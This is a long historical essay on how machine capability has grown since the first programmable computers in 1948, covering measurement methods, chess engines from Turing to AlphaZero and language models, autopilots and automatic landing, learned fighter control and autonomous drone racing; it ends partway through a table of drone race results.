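# The pace of machine capability since the first programmable computers, and what machines may do next

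## The first programmable computers and how machine ability is measured

A machine's capability is what it can do on a stated task under stated conditions, regardless of how many people use it. The electronic computers of 1948 could do arithmetic and follow a list of instructions, but very little else. Computers in 2026 can beat every chess master, fly aircraft, write prose and music, and make pictures that many viewers cannot tell from human work. How fast that change looks depends a good deal on the choice of measure, so the measures need about as much explanation as the machines.

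### Two machines in 1948

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so an operator can give it a new task without rewiring it. The Small-Scale Experimental Machine at Manchester, soon nicknamed the Baby, usually gets the credit for being first. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built it with Geoff Tootill's help, mainly to test a new kind of memory, a cathode-ray tube that held each bit (a single 0 or 1) as a spot of electric charge on its screen. The charge leaked away in about a second, so the circuits kept reading it and writing it back.

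Kilburn's first program ran successfully on 21 June 1948, according to the University of Manchester's *The Baby*. It searched for the highest factor of a number. The engineers began with a small number and within days had worked up to 2^18, or 262,144. The program took 52 minutes and about 2.1 million instructions to find the right answer, 131,072, a rate of about 670 instructions a second. It tried one candidate after another from the top down, whereas a person who notices that 262,144 is even can halve it on paper in a few seconds.

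The Baby had seven types of instruction, listed in the University of Manchester's *Baby Specification*. The operator entered a program bit by bit on a keyboard and read the result as a pattern of dots on a display tube. Lavington's *The Manchester Mark 1* (1975) explains that the machine's arithmetic unit could only subtract, so an addition required a subtraction and a change of sign.

ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania had built for the US Army between 1943 and 1945, was a far bigger machine. At first its operators programmed it by plugging cables and setting switches across several dozen units, which could take days for each new problem. Around April 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realized that ENIAC's banks of ten-position switches, meant for tables of numbers, could hold coded instructions instead, with the machine wired just once to decode them. Adele Goldstine wrote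 the first detailed plan, other groups revised it, and the physicist Nick Metropolis completed the conversion in the spring of 1948. *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) dates the first adequate demonstration to 12 April, ten weeks before the Baby's first run. The new method made ENIAC slower, increasing the time for one addition from 200 microseconds to 1,200.

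| | Manchester Baby, June 1948 | ENIAC after conversion, 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the program could change | 1,024 bits | 200 decimal digits (about 640 bits) |
| Read-only memory | none | 4,000 decimal digits (about 12,800 bits) |
| Time for one addition | 2,880 microseconds | 1,200 microseconds at full clock speed |
| Instruction types | 7 | 79 |
| Longest program | 32 instructions | about 1,460 instructions |
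| Input | keyboard | switches and punched cards |

The figures come from Haigh and colleagues. ENIAC had less working memory than the Baby, but its large read-only store and card readers made it useful. Its first job in the new style simulated nuclear chain reactions for the Los Alamos laboratory by following the random fates of individual neutrons. This was the first computerised Monte Carlo simulation, according to the same historians' *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC*. By August 1952 the converted machine had worked on about 75 problems.

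Historians have never agreed on whether ENIAC was "the first stored-program computer", because its instructions sat on hand-set switches and its programs could not alter them. The Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC* uses the case to show why such firsts are hard to settle. The answer matters little for the pace of later progress, because by the middle of 1948 two machines could change jobs without an engineer reconfiguring them.

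### Why one machine could serve for any task

In 1950 a "computer" could still mean a clerk who did sums. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), compares the electronic computer to such a clerk, who has paper and a book of rules he must follow. In the machine, a store replaces the paper, and part of that store holds the rules. One unit carries out single operations, and another makes sure they happen in the right order.

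Much of the power comes from instructions that depart from the order of the list. A program can send the machine back to an earlier instruction, either always or only if a certain position in the store contains 0. A short program can then repeat the same steps until some condition holds. The Baby's factor program was 17 lines long and produced those 2.1 million operations by repeating instructions.

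Turing also made the stronger claim that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves in steps between definite states. So, "considerations of speed apart", a new computing job requires a new program rather than a new machine. One history can reasonably cover chess, music and flying because the same kind of machine is used for all three. A computer may still be unable to do a job because it has too little storage or is too slow, or because nobody knows what instructions to write.

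### Writing the rules and learning from examples

The direct way to give a machine an ability is to ask a person how they do the task and translate the answer into instructions. This works well for factoring numbers and calculating tax tables, but badly for tasks people can do but can't explain, such as recognising a face. It is also slow. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that a machine able to hold a convincing conversation might need a billion digits. Writing that much would take sixty programmers fifty years, provided "nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

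Turing proposed teaching the machine instead. A programmer would write a fairly simple program, a "child machine", and then educate it, partly with reward and punishment signals that made it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing had tried this himself and did not consider the experiment a success. He also asked how a machine that obeys fixed rules can change its rules, and answered that the procedure for learning stays fixed while the machine can revise the lesser rules it learns.

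Most of the recent progress comes from a later form of this idea, the neural network, which is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. During training, the computer processes an example, compares the output with the wanted one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large set of examples. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, has grown enormously.

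A programmer who writes rules by hand can usually point to the line that produces a result. Turing warned that the teacher of a machine that learns would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it, and that what a machine learns this way is never completely certain. Nobody can list what a trained network can do by reading its numbers. People have to test it, which is one reason tests matter so much in this history.

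Theseus, a wooden mouse that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built at Bell Laboratories in 1950, was an early machine that found its own solution to a problem, in this case a way through a maze of 25 squares. The mouse held only a bar magnet. The working parts were telephone relays under the maze floor, as MIT Technology Review's *Of Mice, Men, and Computers* describes. On its first trip the mouse bumped into walls, turned and tried again until it reached the goal. On the second it made no mistakes and arrived in 12 to 15 seconds, according to Time's *Mouse with a Memory*. Theseus stored the way through only one maze, so it had to search again if Shannon moved the walls.

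### Roser's chart

The economist Max Roser's widely read essay *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (Our World in Data, 2022) begins its timeline with the mouse Theseus and covers some seventy years, up to programs that explained jokes and drew pictures on request. Roser thought the change had been very fast and saw no sign that it was about to stop. He also asked what might come next, but left open whether people would one day read a bestselling novel written by a machine.

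His best-known exhibit is a chart of machine scores on tests of handwriting, speech and image recognition and of language understanding. Because the tests have different scales, the chart rescales each one so that the first machine result is –100 and the human result is 0. A score *s* becomes 100 × (*s* – *human*) / (*human* – *first*). If the first system got 40 percent right and people get 90, a system that gets 65 percent right scores –50, halfway to the human result. The lines for older tests climb slowly, over more than a decade, while those for newer tests pass zero within a few years.

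Roser partly reads this as acceleration, but he warns in a note that the steepness depends on when researchers began to test. Suppose, for example, that a machine would have scored 10 percent in 2000, 40 percent in 2010 and 90 percent, the human level, in 2015. If testing started in 2010, the line rises from –100 to 0 in five years. If testing started in 2000, the same rise takes fifteen years, and the line is at –62.5 in 2010. Researchers tend to start a new test when they think machines have some chance of doing well on it, which makes recent lines steeper than they would otherwise be. The chart is therefore good evidence that machines passed the human scores on these tests, but weak evidence about acceleration.

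### Four kinds of measure

Roser's chart is based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it is useful because anyone can run it again on next year's system. It needs a human baseline, and the choice of humans matters because the range from a beginner to the best person alive is narrow for some tasks and very wide for others. A machine may take decades to cross that range. A benchmark also stops separating the best systems once they score close to the maximum, which is called saturation. Scores then stay flat whether or not the machines are still improving.

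Contests avoid that ceiling, because a better opponent can always turn up. They suit games, where winning is well defined. Elo ratings are calculated from the results of many games, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to take about three-quarters of the available game points. But contests don't suit tasks that have no opponent, such as landing an aeroplane.

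Researchers have no agreed way to score music, pictures or prose, so they often use blind tests, in which the judges do not know whether a person or a machine made the work. Turing's imitation game was a test of this kind. An interrogator types questions to a person and a machine and has to decide which is which.

Suppose judges see pairs of works, one by a human and one by a machine, and correctly identify the machine's in 52 percent of cases, where guessing would average 50. If judges recognise the machine's work in some share *k* of cases and guess in the rest, they will be right in *k* + (1 – *k*)/2 of them. A result of 52 percent therefore means that they recognise it in 4 percent of cases and guess in the other 96 percent. Even the 4 percent may be luck. With 100 independent judgements, guessing alone typically gives a result about 5 points away from 50 percent, and it takes roughly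 2,400 judgements for 52 percent to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A very large study could therefore provide strong evidence that judges do better than guessing, even though they can barely tell the difference.

A blind test also rewards a machine for resembling a person. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the player is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, takes about thirty seconds and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. A machine that answered correctly at once would give itself away, so it has to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass. The result depends on the judges too, since a picture that fools passers-by may not fool a painter.

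The remaining kind of measure is the cost or time of a fixed piece of work. For example, the Baby took 52 minutes to run its program on 262,144, while a processor that executes a billion instructions a second would run the same program in about two milliseconds. This measure works even for tasks at which machines passed people long ago, and economists use a similar one, labour productivity, which is output per hour of human work. However, measuring cost or time doesn't separate the effect of faster machines from that of better methods. Noticing that 262,144 is even, for instance, saves as much time as using a much faster machine.

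### Doubling times

Doubling time is a convenient way to summarize growth at a steady percentage rate. It equals the time between two measurements divided by the number of doublings in that time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later value to the earlier one.

The measured pace of growth in the Manchester machines' memory depends on which kinds of storage are counted. The Baby had 1,024 bits of store in 1948, and by 1950 its successor had about 165,000, on Turing's figures. That is a 161-fold increase, or 7.3 doublings in 24 months, which gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. But nearly all of the new storage was on magnetic tracks. Turing put the electronic tubes, the part comparable with the Baby's memory, at 10,240 bits. Counting only the tubes gives a tenfold increase and a doubling time of 7.2 months, about half the pace.

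Small errors in the values matter much less. An Our World in Data essay gives the training compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. PaLM used about 5.3 million times as much compute, which is 22.3 doublings in ten years, or one every 5.4 months. The essay gives two slightly different figures for PaLM, but switching between them changes the doubling time by less than a day. Two data points cannot show whether growth was steady between them.

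### When a solved task stops counting

People also misjudge progress because they tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this habit, now called the AI effect. A saying known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess and reading printed characters both stopped counting once machines could do them. Anyone who excludes solved problems in this way will conclude that the field never makes progress.

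The habit is not always a mistake. Before anyone had built a strong chess program, it was reasonable to think that good chess required general intelligence, and learning that it did not was a discovery about chess. Labels can also change in the other direction. According to Sugimoto's *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine*, Bell Labs at first regarded Shannon's maze machines as experiments in telephone switching, and that view changed only gradually. It is sensible to define the task beforehand and record when a machine does it, whatever people later call the result.

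The opposite error is to treat a test score as proof of competence at work. Our World in Data cautions that systems which beat people on benchmarks can fail in surprising ways outside them. Jobs involve interruptions and people who change their minds, which tests with clean inputs and known answers leave out. ENIAC's operators had a similar problem in 1948. Their demonstration on 12 April "went off without hitches", according to the machine's log, but when they started the real calculation five days later, it broke down almost at once. By 23 April they were recording no progress and discussing a major overhaul. Metropolis got the machine running reliably on 28 April by cutting its clock speed from 100 to 60 kilohertz, and the calculation was finished on 10 May.

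## Chess

In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules fit on a page, and the result is rarely disputed. The game also has none of the interruptions and changes of mind that cause machines to make mistakes in real jobs. For these reasons it attracted programmers from the start, and their work has produced one of the longest records of machine performance at any skilled task.

### How a program chooses a move

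A chess program treats the possible continuations of a game as a tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. A move by one side is called a ply. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would play perfectly, but no computer can. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 positions. Forty moves by each side would lead to 1,000^40, or 10^120.

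A program therefore looks a few plies ahead and uses a formula, called the evaluation function, to estimate how good each resulting position is. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total. The king counted 200, so losing it outweighed everything else. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop (+2), one more badly placed pawn than Black (–0.5) and six more available moves (+0.6), the position is worth +2.1 to White.

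The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side will choose its best move. This procedure is called minimax. In the small tree below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | Value to White after each Black reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +3, +4 | +1 |
| B | 0, +5, +6 | 0 |
| C | –2, +2, +8 | –2 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so each of White's moves is worth the minimum of its row. White plays A, the move with the highest minimum. A program that played C for the +8 would be relying on a blunder and would probably end up two pawns down.

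Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. Suppose the program goes through the table from left to right and top to bottom. Once it has finished with A, White can be sure of +1. The first reply to B gives 0, so Black can hold White to 0 or less after B, whatever the other two replies are worth. The program therefore drops B without looking at them. It drops C after the first reply, –2, for the same reason. It has evaluated five positions instead of nine.

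The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it took C first, then B, then A, and went through each row from right to left, it would have to evaluate all nine positions. If every position has *b* moves and the program searches to an even depth of *d* plies, alpha-beta with the best possible order examines 2*b*^(*d*/2) – 1 final positions instead of *b*^*d*. For 30 moves and four plies, that is 1,799 instead of 810,000. A program that usually tries the best moves first can search about twice as far ahead in the same time.

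A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If the last move searched is a queen taking a pawn, the formula counts the pawn but not the recapture that wins the queen. Shannon proposed continuing the search through captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and programs still do this.

### The Elo formula

In Arpad Elo's system, the expected score of a player rated *R* against an opponent rated *R*ₒ, with a draw counting as half a point, is

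*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ₒ – *R*)/400)),

which is the form that Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use to rate language models. For a player 200 points stronger than the opponent, the exponent is –0.5, 10^–0.5 is 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 76 percent. A 400-point advantage gives 91 percent, which means ten points won for every point lost. Beginners start at around 800, and the title of grandmaster requires 2500.

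### From a paper program to Deep Blue

In 1948 Turing and his friend David Champernowne, an economist, began to write a chess program for a computer that did not yet exist. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates the program's publication to 1951 and counts it as the first program able to play a full game. With no computer to run it, Turing worked through the rules on paper, taking perhaps half an hour a move. In the best-known game, the program lost to one of his colleagues.

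Shannon had described two ways to search. A Type A program examines every move to a fixed depth. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, which a machine examining a million a second would take nearly 17 minutes to search. A Type B program looks only at moves that seem promising and follows those further. Early programmers, who didn't yet have alpha-beta, preferred Type B, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, but Type B programs sometimes discarded crucial moves.

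In 1956, a team at Los Alamos simplified the game. Their program played on a six-by-six board without bishops and took about 12 minutes to look two moves ahead for each side. It beat a beginner who had learned the rules about a week earlier. A program by Alex Bernstein played complete games on the full board from about 1957. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts gives that program a rating of about 800 but found no transparent source for the number, so the start of the rating series is uncertain.

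Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack VI, written at MIT, entered human tournaments in 1967 and played at the level of an ordinary club amateur, with a rating of around 1400. In the 1970s faster processors and more efficient search brought Type A programs back. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built a machine, Belle, with circuits designed only for chess. It examined about 160,000 positions a second, and in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the US title of master, with a rating of about 2250.

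Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought a few years later, and it searched several times faster than Belle. In 1988 it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament, and its results soon reached grandmaster level, a rating of roughly 2550. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, still won both of his games against it in 1989. IBM hired Deep Thought's designers, who then built Deep Blue.

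Deep Blue combined alpha-beta pruning with a complicated evaluation function that its makers wrote and tuned by hand (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026). It won its first game against Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, but Kasparov won three of the next five and drew two, taking the match 4–2. Internet Chess Club (2025) credits the 1996 machine with 256 chess chips and 200 million positions a second, but that speed is more often attributed to the rebuilt machine of 1997, and the 1996 version was probably about half as fast. The rebuilt machine won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, nearly thirty years after the date by which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had expected a computer champion.

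Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle, but that is only enough speed to search about four plies deeper, or two more moves by each side. Each extra ply multiplies the work by at least the square root of 30, about 5.5, even with perfect pruning. Searching two moves further is still a large advantage at this level.

The 1997 match is weak evidence of who was stronger. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating advantage of 58 points, but with so few games the true difference could easily be 200 points higher or lower. AI Impacts makes the same objection to treating 1997 as the crossover and prefers 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on a Swedish rating list. Kasparov's peak, the highest human rating at the time, was 2851. If the crossover came in 2006, machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to better than any human. That estimate relies on the uncertain 1957 rating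 and assumes that the Swedish and human rating scales match.

### How fast the ratings rose

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has the longest list of chess program ratings. It has programs play each other thousands of times on standard hardware at tournament speed. Its first leader, in 1984, was a home chess computer with a rating of 1631, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3558, a gain of 1,927 points in 36 years, or about 54 a year.

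Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady gain in rating means exponential growth in the ratio of points won to points lost. Each extra 120 Elo points doubles that ratio. At 54 Elo points a year, the best program's ratio against a fixed old opponent doubled about every two and a quarter years.

A table on the computer-chess site rebel13.nl allows the same calculation for two newer lists, CCRL and CEGT, whose volunteers run their own tournaments.

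| List | Period | Leader's rating at start and end | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1984–2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| Swedish | 2006–2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |
| CCRL | 2006–2016 | 2921 to 3301 | 38 |
| CCRL | 2016–2021 | 3301 to 3506 | 41 |
| CEGT | 2006–2016 | 2807 to 3313 | 51 |
| CEGT | 2016–2021 | 3313 to 3585 | 54 |

The Swedish list slowed somewhat after 2006, while the other two barely changed pace. The measured pace depends more on the list than on the period. AI Impacts looked for jumps in the Swedish ratings between 1984 and 2018 and found none as large as ten years of earlier progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years of progress, though another AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, dates it to 2007 and puts it at slightly more than five. The jump was partly due to a change of equipment, because the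 testers moved some programs to faster computers just as a new version of Rybka reached the list.

The slowdown is much clearer in the ratings of the best machine anywhere than in those of programs that ordinary people could buy. The best rating rose by 56 points a year between 1957, when it was about 800, and 1983, when Belle reached 2250. It rose by only 28 points a year from Belle to Rybka in 2006. These figures are rough because they mix rating scales, but the home computer of 1984 was some 600 points behind Belle, and much of the rapid climb on the Swedish list was cheap machines catching up with expensive ones.

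The best human players have also improved, but slowly. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* puts Bobby Fischer's peak rating at 2785 in 1972 and Magnus Carlsen's at 2882 in May 2014, a record that still stands. That is a gain of 97 points in 42 years, or about 2.3 a year.

### AlphaZero and learned evaluation

Until 2017 every top engine relied on an evaluation function that people had written. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind, started with only the rules. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result.

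To choose a move, AlphaZero ran a search that repeatedly followed promising lines from the current position, used the network to forecast the game's result from the end of each line, and averaged the forecasts for each move along the way. It explored moves with higher averages more often, and usually played the one it had explored most. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself in this way. After each batch, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the search's choices and its forecasts came closer to the actual results. The search played better than the network alone, so training the network to copy it improved the network, which in turn improved the search.

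DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. That score corresponds to an advantage of only about 100 Elo points, and critics complained about Stockfish's settings. More strikingly, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its judgement of each position must have been far better.

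Developers of conventional engines adopted learned evaluation but kept their own search methods. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, added a small neural network first developed for shogi, or Japanese chess. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so an ordinary processor can update its output quickly enough for alpha-beta search. The leader's rating rose by 125 points on the CEGT list that year, compared with 46 the year before, but by only 38 on the CCRL list.

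Some networks now play well without search. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the current network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the style of AlphaZero, as near-superhuman when it simply plays the move it ranks highest.

### The top ratings in 2026

The highest 2026 figure comes from *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026), a second-hand compilation that lists Stockfish 17.1 at a CCRL rating of 3653 in March, 771 points above Carlsen's peak. The Elo formula would give the engine almost 99 percent of the points against him, but the formula doesn't really apply to this comparison.

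Elo ratings only measure differences within a group of players who meet one another. Adding 500 points to every rating on a list would not change the results it predicts. Top engines play almost entirely against other engines, so very few games link their ratings to those of people. Scales differ even among people. Grandmasters need a rating of 2500 for the title, but their median rating for fast games on the website Lichess is 2730.

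Rating differences between engines can also be misleading. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, reported in the forum thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* that gaps on the usual rating lists shrink by about a third when the same engines play Leela instead. Conventional engines may partly be getting better at beating other conventional engines. If his result holds generally, a gain of 50 points a year on the lists corresponds to about 33 against a different kind of opponent. The best engines are clearly far stronger than any person, but any estimate of the gap is a guess.

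### Language models at the board

Large language models learn chess incidentally, from the games and commentary in their training text. In one experiment, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, lost every game to the weakest setting of Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves, according to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025). The same paper cites an estimated rating of about 1750 for the later GPT-3.5 Turbo.

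Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black and could ask for the board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer, won 45 percent of their games on average. The other models won 0.7 percent and forfeited 72 percent by failing to follow the instructions. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 games. Against a chess engine, o3 at its low setting earned a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale.

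The test conditions probably explain much of why o3 played so much worse than GPT-3.5. Earlier tests often had a model continue the written record of a game, which is how chess usually appears in training text. Kolasani's team instead showed models the current position without the moves that had led to it. Small changes to the test also made a large difference. Against the random player, o4-mini's score rose from 73 to 97 percent when the prompt supplied all the information and the model only had to name a move.

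Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tested whether models could find the single best move in each of 100 new positions, so they did not have to finish a game. The best model scored below 40 percent at publication in December 2025. Five human players, most rated between 1700 and 2400, tried 20 puzzles each and scored between 40 and 75 percent.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *ChessArena* (2026) reports more than 800 games by 13 models, none of which could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates a human amateur. In October, Bhaskar and colleagues published Lichess-scale ratings of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had played 32 games against eight engines, which gives a margin of about 175 points either way by the standard error formula. The order of the two is therefore uncertain, and both might well have rated lower in a less convenient format. They are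 clearly far ahead of o3, even allowing for the change of scale.

These are the ratings of strong amateurs. Gemini 3.1 Pro should average about one point per 22 games against the median grandmaster. GPT-5.6 Sol plays roughly as well as Stockfish limited to examining 100 positions per move. A game with Sol often costs more than $15.

### Was the progress narrow?

Shannon conceded that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped a solution would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems". The usual objection is that it did not help with those problems. Kolasani and colleagues say that chess engines are tailored to the game and unable to generalise, which is mostly right for Deep Blue. Its knowledge of pawn structure is useless anywhere else, and its chips were designed to generate chess moves.

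The search methods used in chess carried over to other games. Minimax and alpha-beta work in any two-player game with nothing hidden, provided somebody can write a decent evaluation function. They worked well in draughts and Othello but not in Go, where nobody could write one. Self-play let programs learn the evaluation function instead. DeepMind trained the same algorithm separately on chess, shogi and Go. Its successor MuZero, listed in the *'AI chess' directory*, also played Atari video games, and learned a model of each game instead of starting with the rules.

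Self-play needs millions of easily simulated practice games and an indisputable result for each. Few jobs offer either, so even AlphaZero's generality was mostly limited to games. AI Impacts left open whether playing several games with one system was a sudden leap, because it had not checked how hard anyone had previously tried to build one.

Language models also support the objection, because skill at other tasks did not bring skill at chess. They could write essays and computer programs while still losing at chess to opponents that moved at random. However, Kolasani's team found a moderate correlation between models' results at chess and at competitive programming.

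The best chess player among the language models is a hybrid of Leela's network and a small language model, which Bhaskar's group connected so that the system could explain its moves in English. Its rating was 1782 early in further training and later reached 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster. A version given a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's network was rated 514, the same as a rival model that had lost all 32 of its games.

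## Flying aircraft

An aircraft's computer has to work while the aircraft is moving, using sensor readings of speed, height and direction that may be wrong, whereas a chess program can search for minutes from a position that is recorded exactly. Keeping an aeroplane level and on course still takes very little computation, and machines could do it before there were computers.

### How an autopilot holds a heading

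An autopilot works by feedback. It measures the difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing, moves a control surface to reduce that difference, and measures again.

Suppose an aeroplane is flying on a heading of 080 degrees, and the pilot selects 090, due east. The error is 10 degrees. A simple autopilot might set a target of one degree of bank per degree of error, so the initial target is 10 degrees of bank to the right. To reach it, the autopilot deflects the ailerons, the hinged surfaces near the wingtips, by half a degree for each degree of bank still needed. The deflection is 5 degrees when the wings are level, 2 degrees when the bank reaches 6 degrees, and zero at 10.

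A banked aeroplane turns at a rate of *g* tan *φ* / *V*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *φ* the bank angle and *V* the speed. Here the rate is 9.81 × 0.176 / 100, or 0.0173 radians a second, which is about one degree a second. After one second the error is 9 degrees, so the autopilot reduces the bank to 9 degrees and the turn slows down. Each further second removes about a tenth of the remaining error, leaving 8.1 degrees, then 7.3, then 6.6, and the error falls below one degree after 22 seconds. This calculation leaves out the time the aeroplane takes to roll.

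The same loop corrects for a gust of wind without any information about the cause. But with five degrees of bank per degree of error, the aeroplane could still be banked when it reached 090 and swing past it. The loop also cannot detect an error in its sensor. If the compass reads five degrees low, the autopilot will hold 095 indefinitely with a measured error of zero.

### From gyroscopes to automatic landing

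The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser near Paris in 1914. A spinning gyroscope keeps its direction while the aircraft tilts, which gives a reference for measuring the tilt. Sperry flew past the judges with both hands in the air while his mechanic walked out along the wing. In September 1947, nine months before the Manchester Baby ran its first program, a US Air Force C-54 transport took off from Newfoundland, flew to England and landed under automatic control, with a crew on board who did not touch the controls.

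Automatic landing took longer to reach airline service, because an error close to the ground leaves no time to recover. Two radio beams from the airport mark the runway's centreline and the angle of descent, and the autopilot corrects any deviation from them. In the last few metres, it uses height readings from a radio altimeter to time when it raises the nose. A British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965, though the early system controlled only the vertical part of the landing.

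British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings. No single set of electronics was that reliable, so the designers of the Trident airliner used three and let two outvote a faulty third. If each set fails once in 10,000 landings, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same landing is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or one in 33 million. Much of aviation safety still depends on this kind of calculation and on its assumption that failures are independent.

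In 1972 NASA flew an F-8 fighter with digital fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a computer that moves the control surfaces. The Airbus A320 brought this to airliners in 1988. Its computers normally prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it beyond 67 degrees. In November 1988 the uncrewed Soviet space shuttle Buran orbited the Earth twice and landed itself in a strong crosswind, about three metres from the runway's centreline.

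Automatic landing reached small aircraft only in 2020, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Garmin's Autoland for emergencies. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when the pilot stops responding. It then picks an airport, flies there, talks to controllers in a synthetic voice and lands. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real emergency.

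On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The Autoland system started automatically and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes a landing "without the aid of a pilot", but the two pilots on board were conscious. According to the operator's account in the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, they had put on oxygen masks and then decided to leave the system engaged, ready to take over if it failed. The landing shows that the system can work outside a test programme, but a single success is little evidence of how often it would fail.

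### Learned flying in fighters

All these systems follow control rules that engineers wrote. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested learned control in its AlphaDogfight trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, had learned by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train AlphaZero. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

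The conditions favoured the program. The simulator gave it its opponent's exact position and movement, which a pilot in a real dogfight has to judge by eye. The human flew with a virtual-reality headset and felt no acceleration. The program also won many exchanges by shooting while the two aircraft flew straight at each other, which US Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The score is therefore good evidence that the program could aim precisely and control the aircraft quickly when it had perfect information, but the contest involved only one pilot and no real aircraft.

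DARPA and the Air Force moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. Learned programs first controlled it in December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at distances down to about 600 metres. The X-62A reportedly had no radar at the time and received the other aircraft's position over a data link, so the software still did not have to find its opponent. The two safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. The tests showed that learned control could work in a real jet and stay within safety rules, which the simulated contest could not show. DARPA did not say who won, so the tests provide no public measure of the software's skill against a human pilot.

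### Drone racing

Drone racing offers a way to compare machines with human pilots. The pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates, watching video from a camera on the drone, and the fastest time wins. The survey *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023) traces competitions for self-flying drones back to 2016. At the AlphaPilot event in 2019, a professional pilot flew the course in six seconds, while the two best autonomous drones took almost twice as long.

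Three years later a drone called Swift raced three human champions in a hangar near Zurich. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Swift had a camera, an inertial sensor that measured acceleration and rotation, and a map of the track. One neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera image. The software estimated the drone's position by comparing where the corners appeared in the image with where the gates were on the map. It combined this estimate with one based on the inertial sensor and the movement of the surroundings across the image. A second, small network turned the combined estimate into commands for thrust and rotation, the same commands that human pilots give.

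The second network learned in simulation, with a reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. Because simulators are imperfect, the team also flew the real drone around the track while external cameras recorded its true position. They measured how far the real sensor readings and movements differed from the simulated ones, added those errors to the simulator, and trained the network further. During races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

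| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best race time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |

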